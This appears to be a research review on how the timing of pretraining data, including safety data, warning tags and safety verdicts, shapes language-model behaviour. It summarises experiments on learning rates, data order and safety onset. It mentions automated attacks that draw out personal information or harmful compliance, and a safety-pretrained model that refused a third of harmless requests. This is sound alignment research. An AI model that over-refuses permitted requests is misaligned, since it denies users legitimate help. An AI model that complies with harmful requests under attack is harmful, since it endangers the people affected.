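L(a, b) = ½(100a² + 0.01b²)

Pretraining brings both weights to zero. The loss is steep along a and nearly flat along b. Suppose the behaviour we care about depends on b, and late data favour b = 1 by adding this term to the loss:

½ · 0.01(b − 1)²

At the new minimum the two slopes cancel, so 0.01b + 0.01(b − 1) = 0, which gives b = 0.5. The behaviour has moved halfway to its target, and the pretraining loss has risen by only ½ · 0.01 · 0.5² = 0.00125. There is no barrier between the old minimum and the new one, so the model is still in the same basin.

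If the behaviour depended on a instead, the same pull would give 100a + 0.01(a − 1) = 0, or a ≈ 0.0001. Moving a to 0.5 would take a pull 10,000 times as strong and raise the pretraining loss by 12.5. Late data can therefore change behaviour that depends on flat directions while barely raising the pretraining loss, but it has little effect on behaviour that depends on steep ones.

A direction can be flat because it affects little of the text. Suppose b strongly affects predictions about how AI assistants act, with a curvature of 10 on that text, but that text is only 0.1% of the corpus. Averaged over the corpus, the curvature is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, as in the example. If 1% of the late data were new documents on which b also had a curvature of 10, their pull would be 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and b would move to 0.1 / (0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

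Lanzillotta and Hofmann identify one way real networks acquire flat directions. In their image classifiers, many neurons are active for only some inputs. A change to a neuron's incoming weights can therefore leave the network's outputs the same on the measured pictures while changing them on others.

The toy case shows where training would end up, but getting there can take many steps. In plain gradient descent, the learning rate must stay below about 0.02, or each step along *a* overshoots by more than the last. At a rate of 0.01, *b* takes about 3,500 steps to move halfway to its new minimum, and at 0.001 it takes about 35,000. A short final stage with a low learning rate could therefore end well before the behaviour has shifted, although optimizers such as Adam need fewer steps because they take relatively larger ones along flat directions.

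### What the second step would need

A basin fixes a trait only if data seen late in training can't change the trait much while the model stays in the basin. This could be true of a trait that lies along a steep direction of the pretraining loss, which would require the trait to affect predictions on a large share of ordinary text. The way a model keeps track of what a speaker knows or wants might qualify, since it helps predict much dialogue and fiction. Whether an AI assistant refuses a dangerous request is less likely to qualify, because it affects so few tokens.

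Some theoretical work seems to place alignment along steep directions, but it concerns a different loss. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a model that already behaves as intended and ask how further fine-tuning could damage it. For a small change Δ in the weights, the damage is about

½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's answers are on alignment examples. They argue that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity. In the toy case, that would be like an alignment loss of ½ · 100(b − 1)², which is steep in b even though the pretraining loss is flat in b. Small movements along b would then change the model's conduct a great deal while pretraining did little to prevent them. That would make alignment fragile, which is nearly the opposite of fixing it early.

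A better defence of early commitment is that the effect of late data may depend on features the model formed early. Suppose behaviour depends on the product f · b, where f is the strength of some internal feature and b is how much the model uses it. If early training left f at zero, changing b would have no effect. Juneja and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kumar and colleagues (2022) in which fine-tuning rescales existing features instead of learning new ones. The networks that kept relying on boxes are consistent with that account.

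It is unclear how far the reply applies to language models. By late in pretraining, a model has seen a lot of text about honesty, deception, obedience and harm, so it probably has many of the relevant features. Late data would then only need to change how the model uses those features when acting as an assistant. Suppose copies were forked late and given opposite alignment data. If they behaved differently but had no loss barrier between them, even when loss was measured on text about AI assistants, their shared basin could not have fixed their behavior.

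## Which leaves the deeper mark, data seen early or data seen late?

For most of what a language model learns, late data probably have a stronger lasting effect than early data, as long as the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn from the late data. Early data have lasting effects mainly on low-level features, such as the textures in pictures or the sounds of speech. They can also have lasting effects when later data are too scarce to determine what the model should do. This evidence comes from experiments that change the order of the data directly, so it does not depend on the basin argument.

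Alignment data have something of both cases. They concern high-level behaviour, which networks usually revise easily, but they are scarce.

### Early damage that later training did not repair

In biology, a critical period is a stage of early life in which a temporary problem, such as an untreated cataract, can cause permanent harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, gave image classifiers a similar handicap. They first trained a network only on blurred pictures, made by shrinking 32 × 32 pixel images to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it on sharp pictures for 160 epochs, as many as the comparison network received in total.

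If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. In another test, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points. It did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or none late in training. Networks trained at a constant learning rate showed the same pattern, so a falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

Early training on upside-down pictures or shuffled class labels did no lasting harm, and the network soon recovered once the researchers corrected the problem. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that there is no fine detail to see.

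A lack of early alignment data seems more like the shuffled labels than the blur. A model trained on ordinary text still learns grammar, facts and what people mean by honesty or harm. It must later revise how an AI assistant behaves, much as the classifier had to revise which label went with which picture. This comparison favours the late-shaping reading. Very heavy filtering could be more like the blur if it removed a whole kind of text the model needs to form some concept.

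One weakness of this comparison is that the classifier's later training gave it the right label for thousands of pictures of every class, whereas alignment documents cover only a few of the situations a model will encounter. Early habits might still determine what the model does in the others.

### Why depth and scarce data preserve early habits

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied that possibility in networks simple enough to analyse. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another:

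output = W_D ⋯ W₂ W₁ × input

A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but a network with several layers learns differently. If σ is the strength of one feature and g is the slope of the loss with respect to it, an equation that Arora and colleagues derived in 2019 gives

rate of change of σ = −D · σ^(2 − 2/D) · g

where D is the number of layers. With one layer, the power is zero, so a feature's current strength doesn't affect how fast it grows. With two layers, a feature that is 100 times as strong as another grows 100 times as fast for the same slope. With three layers, it grows about 460 times as fast. Whatever the network learns first therefore gets a head start.

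Kleinman and colleagues trained a network in which two parallel stacks of layers jointly produced the output. When they stopped one stack from learning for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature, and the blocked stack never caught up. A block of the same length starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. The network as a whole learned the same task either way, so the early block changed only how it computed the answers.

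In a further experiment, where the answers could differ, a network first trained on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then had to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table built from five. Long training on the more complex table made the network worse at the simpler one, and the harm was greater with three layers than with two. A one-layer network was unaffected, but it could not fill in missing entries even without the earlier training. Training on a simpler table before a more complex one did no harm.

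The damage also depended on the amount of data. It lasted when the network had 2,000 of the 10,000 entries to train on but disappeared when it had 3,000 or 4,000. When there are few entries, many tables fit the data and early training influences which one the network learns, but with enough entries only the right table fits.

This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect early data to matter for alignment. It also suggests that late alignment documents should cover a wide range of situations, since many similar documents would still leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined.

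### Language models that saw another kind of text first

The most direct test in language models comes from Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They define primacy as a gap in performance that persists after two models have gone through the same later training:

primacy = lim (t → ∞) [ loss after other data first − loss after target data first ]

Both losses are measured on the target data, so a positive value means that training on other data first did lasting harm. In practice, training continues until performance on the target data seems to have stopped improving.

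The first experiments used small vision networks. Some networks trained on images with random labels for their first 30,000 updates, while others began with the real task. All then trained for 120,000 updates, three of every four on the real task and the fourth on a new set of random labels. Narrow networks were much less accurate at the end if they had started with random labels. The gap shrank as the networks became wider, and almost vanished in the widest.

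By the end, the networks had largely forgotten the original random labels, but the harm remained. Narrow networks also reused more of the same neurons for both tasks. Harwani and Zheng suggest that a wide network can use fresh neurons for the new task, while a narrow one must repurpose old ones. The overlap and the harm fell together, which fits that explanation but does not prove it.

The language experiments used models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, each model trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three of every four steps used English and the fourth used the other kind of text. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. At all three sizes, models that started with something other than English ended with substantially higher English loss, by an amount that depended on which text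 came first.

The remedy, which they call Exposure Therapy, mixes a little of the later data into training from the start. The researchers set aside a fixed sample of 10% of the English text. At each step, a batch from this sample had a 30% chance of replacing the planned batch. These replacements continued through both halves of training and added no steps. In the 1-billion-weight models, Exposure Therapy reduced the English loss for every combination of texts, and also reduced the average loss over English and the other text.

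These results are weaker evidence about order than they first appear, because the amount of English differed between the groups:

| Training order | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other text first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other text first, with early exposure | 30% | 82.5% | 56.3% |

Models that began with English were trained on 2.3 times as much of it as those that began with something else, which may account for much of the gap. Harwani and Zheng say that each half was largely long enough for the models to converge, in which case the extra English should matter little. But the largest model was trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes, or 1.4 bytes per weight, and a model trained on so little data would normally keep improving with more English. By comparison, the K2 model described earlier was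 pretrained on about 40 tokens per weight, and a token is usually several bytes.

The same problem affects the remedy, which gave the models 50% more English and brought the overall mixture closer to an even split. Since the average loss weighted the two kinds of text equally, a more even mixture could have improved it regardless of the order. Adding the same extra English only in the second half would show whether early exposure helps in itself.

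This problem affects the vision results less, because the second phase was much longer than the first. Networks that started with the real task saw only a third more of it. The evidence that spare capacity protects a network also comes mainly from the vision experiments. In the language experiments, Harwani and Zheng trained larger models on more data, intending to keep them short of capacity.

Developers usually teach models general language before specialised skills, so the researchers also tested models that read English first and code, mathematics, German or Finnish second. Early exposure to the second kind of text generally helped these models too. But when the second half of training contained only the new text, early exposure made little difference for code and mathematics, at least in the 100-million-weight models tested this way. It still helped with German and Finnish, which share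 less structure with English. Alignment documents written in English share most of their structure with ordinary web text, so in this respect they are closer to code and mathematics, where starting late did little harm.

### What a forgotten language leaves behind

Early data can leave traces that ordinary tests miss. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, as happens to some children adopted from abroad. When a model moved from German to French, its ability to recognise German collapsed within 4,000 updates. Its final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

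The early German had still changed the model. In the lowest four layers, which process basic features of sound, its responses to German speech were somewhat closer to a German model's than a French-only model's were. The higher layers showed almost no trace of German. When retrained on German, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had never been trained on German. It also learned faster than a model trained on English and then French, so the advantage came from German in particular.

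Replacing the lowest layers with those of a French-only model removed a significant part of the advantage. Plantinga and colleagues trained without the usual late learning-rate decay, so small late updates cannot explain why the traces survived.

In the experiment, as in the image results, later training changed the model's behaviour but left some low-level features in place. If the same is true of conduct, late alignment data could change what a model does while leaving its earlier conduct easier to relearn than one would expect from testing the model. Whether fine-tuning brings that conduct back is a separate question.

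### How the learning rate weights each step

Much of the effect of timing may come simply from the learning rate. Take a single direction in weight space along which the loss has curvature h. A step at time t moves the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate η(t). Each later step then removes part of that movement by pulling the weights back towards the minimum for the rest of the data. With small steps, what remains at the end is proportional to

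influence(t) = η(t) · exp( −h ∫ₜ¹ η(s) ds )

where time runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. Early steps are larger because the learning rate is higher, but more training follows to undo them.

Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from η₀ to zero, so that η(t) = η₀(1 − t). The integral is then η₀(1 − t)²/2, and the influence is greatest at

t = 1 − 1/√(hη₀)

as long as hη₀ is at least 1. If hη₀ is smaller, the influence is greatest at the very start. The table shows how the balance shifts, assuming that the data push equally hard at every step:

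| hη₀ | Influence peaks at | Share from first 10% of training | Share from last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the start | 15% | 1% |
| 4 | 50% of training | 7% | 2% |
| 25 | 80% | almost 0% | 12% |
| 100 | 90% | almost 0% | 39% |

In these units, η₀ is the learning rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. A run of 100,000 steps that starts at a rate of 0.001 has η₀ = 100. A direction with curvature 1 then has hη₀ = 100, and one with curvature 0.01, like the flat direction in the earlier toy case, has hη₀ = 1.

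Early data therefore have more influence along flat directions, and late data have more along steep ones. The early advantage exists only because early steps are larger. Late data can move the weights just as far if the learning rate is high enough, and with a constant learning rate the final step has the most influence whatever the curvature. Behaviour specific to AI assistants may well lie along flat directions, because it affects so little ordinary text, but this seems to support the early-commitment reading only when early steps are larger.

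Weight decay also weakens the advantage of early data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use a formula for how much each step contributes to the final weights under AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models:

contribution of step i = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ)

Here λ is the strength of weight decay and T is the last step. This has the same form as the influence formula, with λ in place of h, so the effect of early data gradually fades even in a perfectly flat direction. For some of their models with 610 million weights, weight decay alone corresponds to hη₀ of about 9.5, which puts the peak for a flat direction about two-thirds of the way through training.

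The formula predicted what real models retain only after an adjustment that further reduced the influence of early steps. The loss landscape shifts as training goes on, so an early step may lose its effect even if weight decay has not erased it.

The simple model cannot explain critical periods. It predicts that enough further training at a constant learning rate will erase the effect of early data along any direction that is not completely flat, yet Achille and Kleinman both found harm that persisted through such training. The model treats each direction as separate and its curvature as fixed, so it does not account for the new features their networks formed as they learned. Keeping the learning rate high should help late data move the weights, but it may not produce features that early training failed to form.

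### The gains from placing good data late

Developers often save their best data for the end of pretraining. Bergsma and colleagues tested when that works by training models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens. Ten models saw the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text, each in a different tenth of training. To predict the best position, the researchers took a model trained on an even mixture and, after training, measured its loss on each batch in the order it had seen them. The code-rich text helped most when placed where that loss was lowest.

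The best position depended on the learning rate. In one schedule, the rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position was before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the final loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports the same pattern and warns against putting the best data in the last phase. The influence formula predicts this pattern, since a step with a learning rate of zero does not change the weights.

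Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Training on mathematics problems at the end greatly improved the model with 8 billion weights but did not help the one with 405 billion. For the larger model, this stage lasted only 40 million tokens, or about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero. The larger model barely had a chance to learn from the problems, so the result does not show that it had become fixed.

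*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides the most direct test of this interaction and describes more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed number of which were mathematics. The researchers varied only how they spread the mathematics over this second stage and how the learning rate changed.

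When the learning rate fell throughout the stage, the model learned mathematics better if the mathematics text came early, mixed with web text. When the rate was constant, it learned best if all the mathematics came at the end. Both cases used the same starting model and number of mathematics tokens. An advantage for earlier data can therefore come entirely from the learning rate, without any early commitment.

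The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics was added and lowering it only near the end. In the 630-million-parameter model, when the mathematics was added all at once, the best time to start was 60% of the way through the period containing the mathematics. The same pattern held in all 19 comparisons, including those with a larger model of a different design and a test with code instead of mathematics.

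The researchers also analysed a version of the influence model with random noise in the updates. A high learning rate helps the model learn from the new data, while a lower rate at the end reduces the noise. With a constant rate, placing all the new data at the end is optimal. They prove that this is no longer optimal if the rate falls by more than about 37% over the stage and the new data make up a small enough share of the stage's data.

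A smaller comparison in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) suggests the same. The best benchmark score of four runs, 38.10, came from keeping the learning rate high until the final 10% of training and then adding more curated data. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over most of training, the same change in data made the score slightly worse. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes another way to avoid the problem. After the scheduled fall in the learning rate, it resumed training from a late checkpoint at a constant rate and averaged six of the resulting checkpoints.

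These experiments weaken the claim that late alignment data can only refine a model, although they measured knowledge and skills, and conduct may respond differently. They also show why experiments on the timing of alignment data should report the learning rate as well as the dose. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the last 10% of steps account for only 1% of the learning rate summed over the run, so an intervention that starts there is weak as well as late.

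### Reordering the same pretraining data

Studies that reorder a fixed set of documents avoid the problem of unequal doses. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens. They ordered the data randomly or by one of three measures: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. They also trained models with 1 billion weights, using only the random and verb-variety orders.

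The models passed through the same broad phases of learning whatever the order of the training data, but the order did affect particular skills. Ordering by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, though the gain was largest in the small models and absent at 410 million parameters. Ordering by word frequency lowered accuracy on a test of phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points on average.

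The direction of the ordering also mattered, since reversing the verb order in a small model removed much of its advantage in accuracy. Most effects on training stability shrank as the models grew, which suggests that larger models are less sensitive to order. However, sorting by vocabulary also moved whole sources, such as computer code, to different parts of training, so the study cannot separate the effect of easier language from the effect of these sources.

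Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, approached the question from the other end. Using saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, they estimated how much each sampled piece of text moved the weights towards their final values. If S is the squared distance between the current and final weights, the contribution of a batch is

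contribution = S before the step − S after the step

In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000 (28%). At most 1% of the examples pushed the weights away from their final values until about halfway through training, compared with 8–10% near the end. Across models of different sizes, literary text contributed more early in training, while science and technology became more important later.

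By this measure, the middle of training did the most to bring the weights to their final position, but it may not have been the most important period for behaviour. The toy case showed that a small movement in the right direction can change behaviour greatly, and distance in weight space treats all directions alike. Nishida and colleagues also estimated the contributions as if the models had used plain gradient descent, although such models normally use adaptive optimizers. Their results support the claim that different kinds of text matter at different times more strongly than the claim that any one period determines what a model becomes.

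### Traces of when a model learned something

Language models also keep some record of how recently they learned a fact. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with about 1 billion weights on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with made-up ones so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell whether a name came from the first set or the last. The classifier was about 90% accurate, even on names it had not been trained on.

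The signal mostly reflected when the model last saw each set. When the researchers trained the model again on an earlier set, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. More training on a set also moved it toward that end. The gaps between recent stages were larger than those between older ones.

The original order did not disappear completely, however. After the model trained for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, the classifier could still distinguish the first set from the last about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training put no pressure on the model to remove a distinction that did not interfere with the task.

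After further fine-tuning, the model could also identify which stage a name came from with about 80% accuracy. A model might therefore be able to distinguish late alignment documents from what it learned earlier. The experiment does not show which it would follow when the two conflict.

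## What changes when safety data and warning labels start earlier or later?

Warning labels seem to work best when they are in the training text from the start, at least if software later uses them to steer what the model writes. Without such steering, the safest models in the largest experiment were mostly those whose safety data began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining. Neither result is much evidence for or against early commitment, because models given safety data earlier also saw more of it, and those given it late had seen only safe text until then.

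### Labels throughout or only at the end

An early test came from Korbak and colleagues in 2023. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens, aiming for one of three things: less toxic text, less personal information such as names and email addresses, or Python code that keeps to the language's style guide. An automatic scorer R rated every sentence or line of code x to choose its control token:

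token before x = "good" if R(x) ≥ t, otherwise "bad"

Here t is a threshold that the developer chooses. To generate ordinary text, the researchers gave the model the "good" token and then set the probability of both control tokens to zero, which stopped it from switching to "bad" partway through. They left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled so that the model would also train on some plain text.

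The average toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. Discarding the worst documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than labelling did on two of the three tasks.

To test timing, the researchers took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and used the ratings only from that point on. The table gives the results for personal information, measured as the number of items per 1,000 characters of generated text:

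| Ratings used during | Tokens with ratings | Items per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| All of training | 3.3 billion | 1.3 |
| The last 50% | 1.7 billion | 1.8 |
| The last 10% | 0.3 billion | 2.3 |

Using labels early also helped against an automated attacker that searched for prompts likely to draw out personal information. The attacker needed ten rounds to push the model trained with labels throughout to the level that a model trained with labels only late in pretraining reached after one round.

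The late models had other disadvantages besides timing. They had not trained on the control tokens before the switch, and their performance dropped over the next 100 million tokens, which was nearly a third of the remaining training for the models that switched at 90%. In the personal-information runs, the models that switched halfway also trained at a fifth of the learning rate of the model labelled from the start. In the toxicity runs, conditional training used the same learning rate whether it began at the start or later, and the late model still did worse, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

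The amount of feedback could explain the difference, since it fell from 100% to 50% to 10% as the start moved later. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback it receives during training", which leaves open whether the same amount would work as well if it came later.

### Swapping pronouns near the end

In the same year, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested how much changing the data late in training affects a model. Starting from saved checkpoints, they repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7%) for four Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%) this way.

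One test of gender bias gave the models a sentence about two people with different jobs, such as a mover and a librarian, and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. The swap made the stereotyped answer less common at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. A second test compared the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Bias on this test also fell at every size, most of all in the larger models, which had been more biased. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage barely declined.

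This is good evidence that a social bias can still change late in pretraining. The researchers kept the optimizer state and added no new tokens, which avoids two of the problems in the conditional training experiment. The learning rate was also low, at about 11% of its peak when the last 7% of training began, because Pythia's schedule follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak.

However, the intervention was much heavier than a typical dose of alignment documents. It changed a very common kind of word throughout 21 billion tokens, and nothing in that text counteracted the change. Part of the effect may be that the models came to prefer feminine pronouns regardless of the job. The experiment also had no early swap for comparison, so it shows that late data can work but not whether early data would have worked better.

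The researchers also tested the same models for verbatim memory by giving them the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checking whether they reproduced the next 32. A passage's position in training made little difference, although the researchers had expected the models to memorise late passages more often.

### A tag that marks harmful text

The most detailed timing experiment builds on *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied a set of interventions from the first token. They trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web pages with added context, producing 100 billion tokens of synthetic text. They also added refusal dialogues, educational text about morality and warning tags in harmful documents. The attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

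Minder and colleagues later tested the public model from this project and found that it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models. The rate fell to 17.3% when they fine-tuned its base version on their own data, though attacks then succeeded more often. Many of the extra refusals therefore seem to have come from post-training.

Sam and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, took over these interventions and varied when they began. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Except in the group with an onset of 0%, the models first trained on safe text only:

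| Onset | Safe text only | Mixture with interventions | Dose relative to 0% onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 600 billion tokens | 100% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 80% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 40% |
| Never | 600 billion | none | 0% |

The researchers used three interventions. First, a language model rephrased harmful passages to explain their dangers. Second, the most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request, explains why and sometimes offers a safer alternative. Third, other harmful documents stayed in the data with a special token, or tag, scattered through them. The researchers also trained models using only the first two interventions.

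Software inserted the tag at each position of a harmful document with a probability of 5%. A model that has learned this pattern well should therefore predict the tag in proportion to how likely it is that the text is harmful:

P(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × P(the document is harmful, given the text so far)

For example, a tag probability of 4% implies that the model estimates an 80% chance that the document is harmful, and a tag probability of 0.1% implies a 2% chance.

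SafeBeam, a modified form of beam search, uses these probabilities while the model writes. Ordinary beam search develops several possible answers side by side and keeps the likeliest ones. SafeBeam adds a safety check:

1. The software keeps ten partial answers, called beams.
2. It extends them with likely next tokens, which gives a set of candidates.
3. For each candidate, it looks up the probability that the model would write the tag next.
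4. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. It continues from the likeliest remaining candidates, up to a length of 256 tokens.

SafeBeam's check compares candidates with each other, so it keeps the half that looks least harmful even if every candidate is harmful. It therefore depends on the model being able to recognise harmful text and to produce some safe continuations for the search to choose from.

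### Results by decoding method and stage

Sam and colleagues compared SafeBeam with standard decoding, in which the software picks each token at random from the ten most likely and ignores the tag. They tested the models right after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The last test matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. They also tested each model on adversarial text that an automated search had tuned against it.

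The table gives the onsets with the fewest harmful answers:

| Test | Standard decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial text | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under standard decoding, the base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. The next section covers why complete filtering might do worse than rewriting and labelling.

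Timing had the clearest effect after fine-tuning on mathematics, but the best onset for standard decoding after this fine-tuning is uncertain. The revised paper gives it as 0% or 20% in one place, about 20% in another, and 20% to 60% in its abstract. The researchers sampled the answers five times, but this does not measure how much two pretraining runs with the same onset would differ. Small differences between the 0%, 20% and 60% groups are therefore weak evidence that one onset is better than another.

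The paper's overall message also changed between versions. According to the abstract of the first version (January 2026), earlier interventions generally made models more robust, and safety signals should be included early in pretraining. The February 2026 revision favours starting at the beginning of pretraining only for steering with the tag. For standard decoding, it favours starting 20% to 60% of the way through.

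Starting earlier did not make the models refuse many more harmless requests. With standard decoding, models with an onset of 0% or 20% complied with harmless requests slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, an earlier start led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests, but the answers the models gave were more helpful.

The researchers also looked for differences inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that draws one dividing line through a model's internal activity, to separate 500 safe from 500 unsafe web texts. On a separate test set, they measured how often the probe ranked an unsafe text above a safe one. An earlier onset made the two kinds of text slightly easier to separate without tags, and the effect was larger with tags. The texts were easiest to separate in the tagged model with an onset of 0%. Trends were similar in the first and middle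 layers, but separation was best in the last layer.

This fits the SafeBeam results, since the search relies on the model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless text. But under standard decoding, the base model with the cleanest separation was not the safest one. A model can clearly represent the difference between safe and harmful text without using it when generating text.

### How late were the late groups?

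The results under standard decoding seem to count against the early-commitment reading. An onset of 20% comes after 120 billion tokens, which is also when language models would commit to a basin if they did so at the same share of training as ResNet-50. If alignment-relevant behaviour were largely fixed by then, the groups with onsets of 20% and 60% should have done worse than the group that started at 0%, but mostly they did not.

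However, the late groups had seen only safe text until their interventions began, so only the form of curation changed later. A supporter of early commitment could argue that the safe text had already fixed good habits, which the later data then refined. The experiment had no group that trained on unfiltered web text first and received safety data afterwards. That case would matter most to a developer because it would show whether late safety data can repair a model that has already learned from harmful text.

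All three groups with interventions kept them until the end of pretraining. Comparing an onset of 0% with one of 60% therefore measures the effect of adding 360 billion tokens of the intervention mixture before the final 240 billion that both models see. Testing whether early safety data have a lasting effect on their own would require stopping them partway through pretraining.

Sam and colleagues also acknowledged in the first version that they had not held the number of intervention tokens (the dose) equal. In the revision, they reply that a higher dose did not always make a model safer. This is a fair answer for standard decoding. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, the group with an onset of 60% was among the best, though it had only 40% of the full dose.

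The reply is weaker for SafeBeam, because at all three stages the group with the fewest harmful answers had also seen the most tagged text. That extra exposure could account for the entire advantage of starting at 0%. Only on the adversarial test did the groups that started at 20% and 60% do better than the 0% group, despite having seen less tagged text.

A non-monotonic effect doesn't rule out dose as the cause either, because a dose can be too large. The tagged documents still contain harmful text, and a model trained on more of them gets more practice at writing such text. Under standard decoding nothing checks for the tag, so the extra practice might do harm. With SafeBeam, the same documents would help the model recognise what to avoid. Dose could therefore explain why the best onset depends on the decoding method, even if timing itself made no difference.

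A cleaner design would give each run the same 240 billion tokens of the intervention mixture and place them in the first, middle or last 40% of training. The remaining 60% could be safe text in one set of runs and unfiltered web text in another. Each of the original runs took six to seven days on 32 GPUs, so these six runs would take about six weeks on the same hardware.

### Safety verdicts inside the training text

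The tag in these experiments appears at random positions, often before the harmful part of a document. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that this teaches a model little about judging what it has just written. They instead used a small classifier to judge each segment of up to about 100 words, and inserted its verdict after the segment, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. After each "unsafe" verdict they added the token that ends a document, so the model learned to stop there. With ordinary decoding, the model can check its answer as it writes and stop if the answer turns harmful.

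The models had 1.7 billion weights and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned on answers labelled with safety verdicts. One model's pretraining data also included verdicts of this kind, while the other's did not. The model with verdicts in pretraining recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the other. It also gave slightly more false alarms, with 95% of its "unsafe" verdicts correct, compared with 98%. Under attack, it was less likely to stop giving verdicts.

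Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the much wider range of contexts in pretraining. The number of verdicts could explain it just as well. With a verdict at least every few hundred tokens, 100 billion tokens of text contain hundreds of millions of verdicts, far more than any fine-tuning set. The study also did not vary when the verdicts began during pretraining, so it only compares having them throughout with having none.

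Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 135 million to 4 billion weights. As size increased, the models that saw verdicts only in fine-tuning improved quickly at recognising unsafe text, but they never caught up with the models that saw verdicts earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may need verdicts only in a later part of the pretraining text, which would avoid much of the labelling, but they did not test this. For values, the trend may run the other way, because Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of an early start was greater in the larger of their two models.

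The same paper gives one reason why safe text alone may not be enough. In a toy world of invented drugs and health effects, the researchers counted a text as harmful only if it named a drug that would cause a given injury. They removed all such texts but kept ordinary statements about side effects, and the model could still work out the harmful answers from those. It complied with 31% of harmful requests when the researchers supplied the first word or so of its answer, and with 43% after harmless fine-tuning.

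Adding verdicts to the same filtered text reduced these rates to 8% and 2%. Removing every mention of a bad outcome also brought them close to zero, but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. If real models behave similarly, this would help explain why the model that saw only safe text did so badly in the timing experiment.

### Consequences for conditional training

Taken at face value, the evidence favours labelling from the start of pretraining when a developer plans to use the labels during generation. Both timing experiments with control tokens support this, although their models differ more than tenfold in size and use the tokens differently. Korbak and colleagues gave the model a "good" token to continue from, while SafeBeam steers away from a token that marks harm. Either method works only if the model has learned to connect the token with many kinds of text. That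 probably takes many examples, and labelling that starts late provides fewer.

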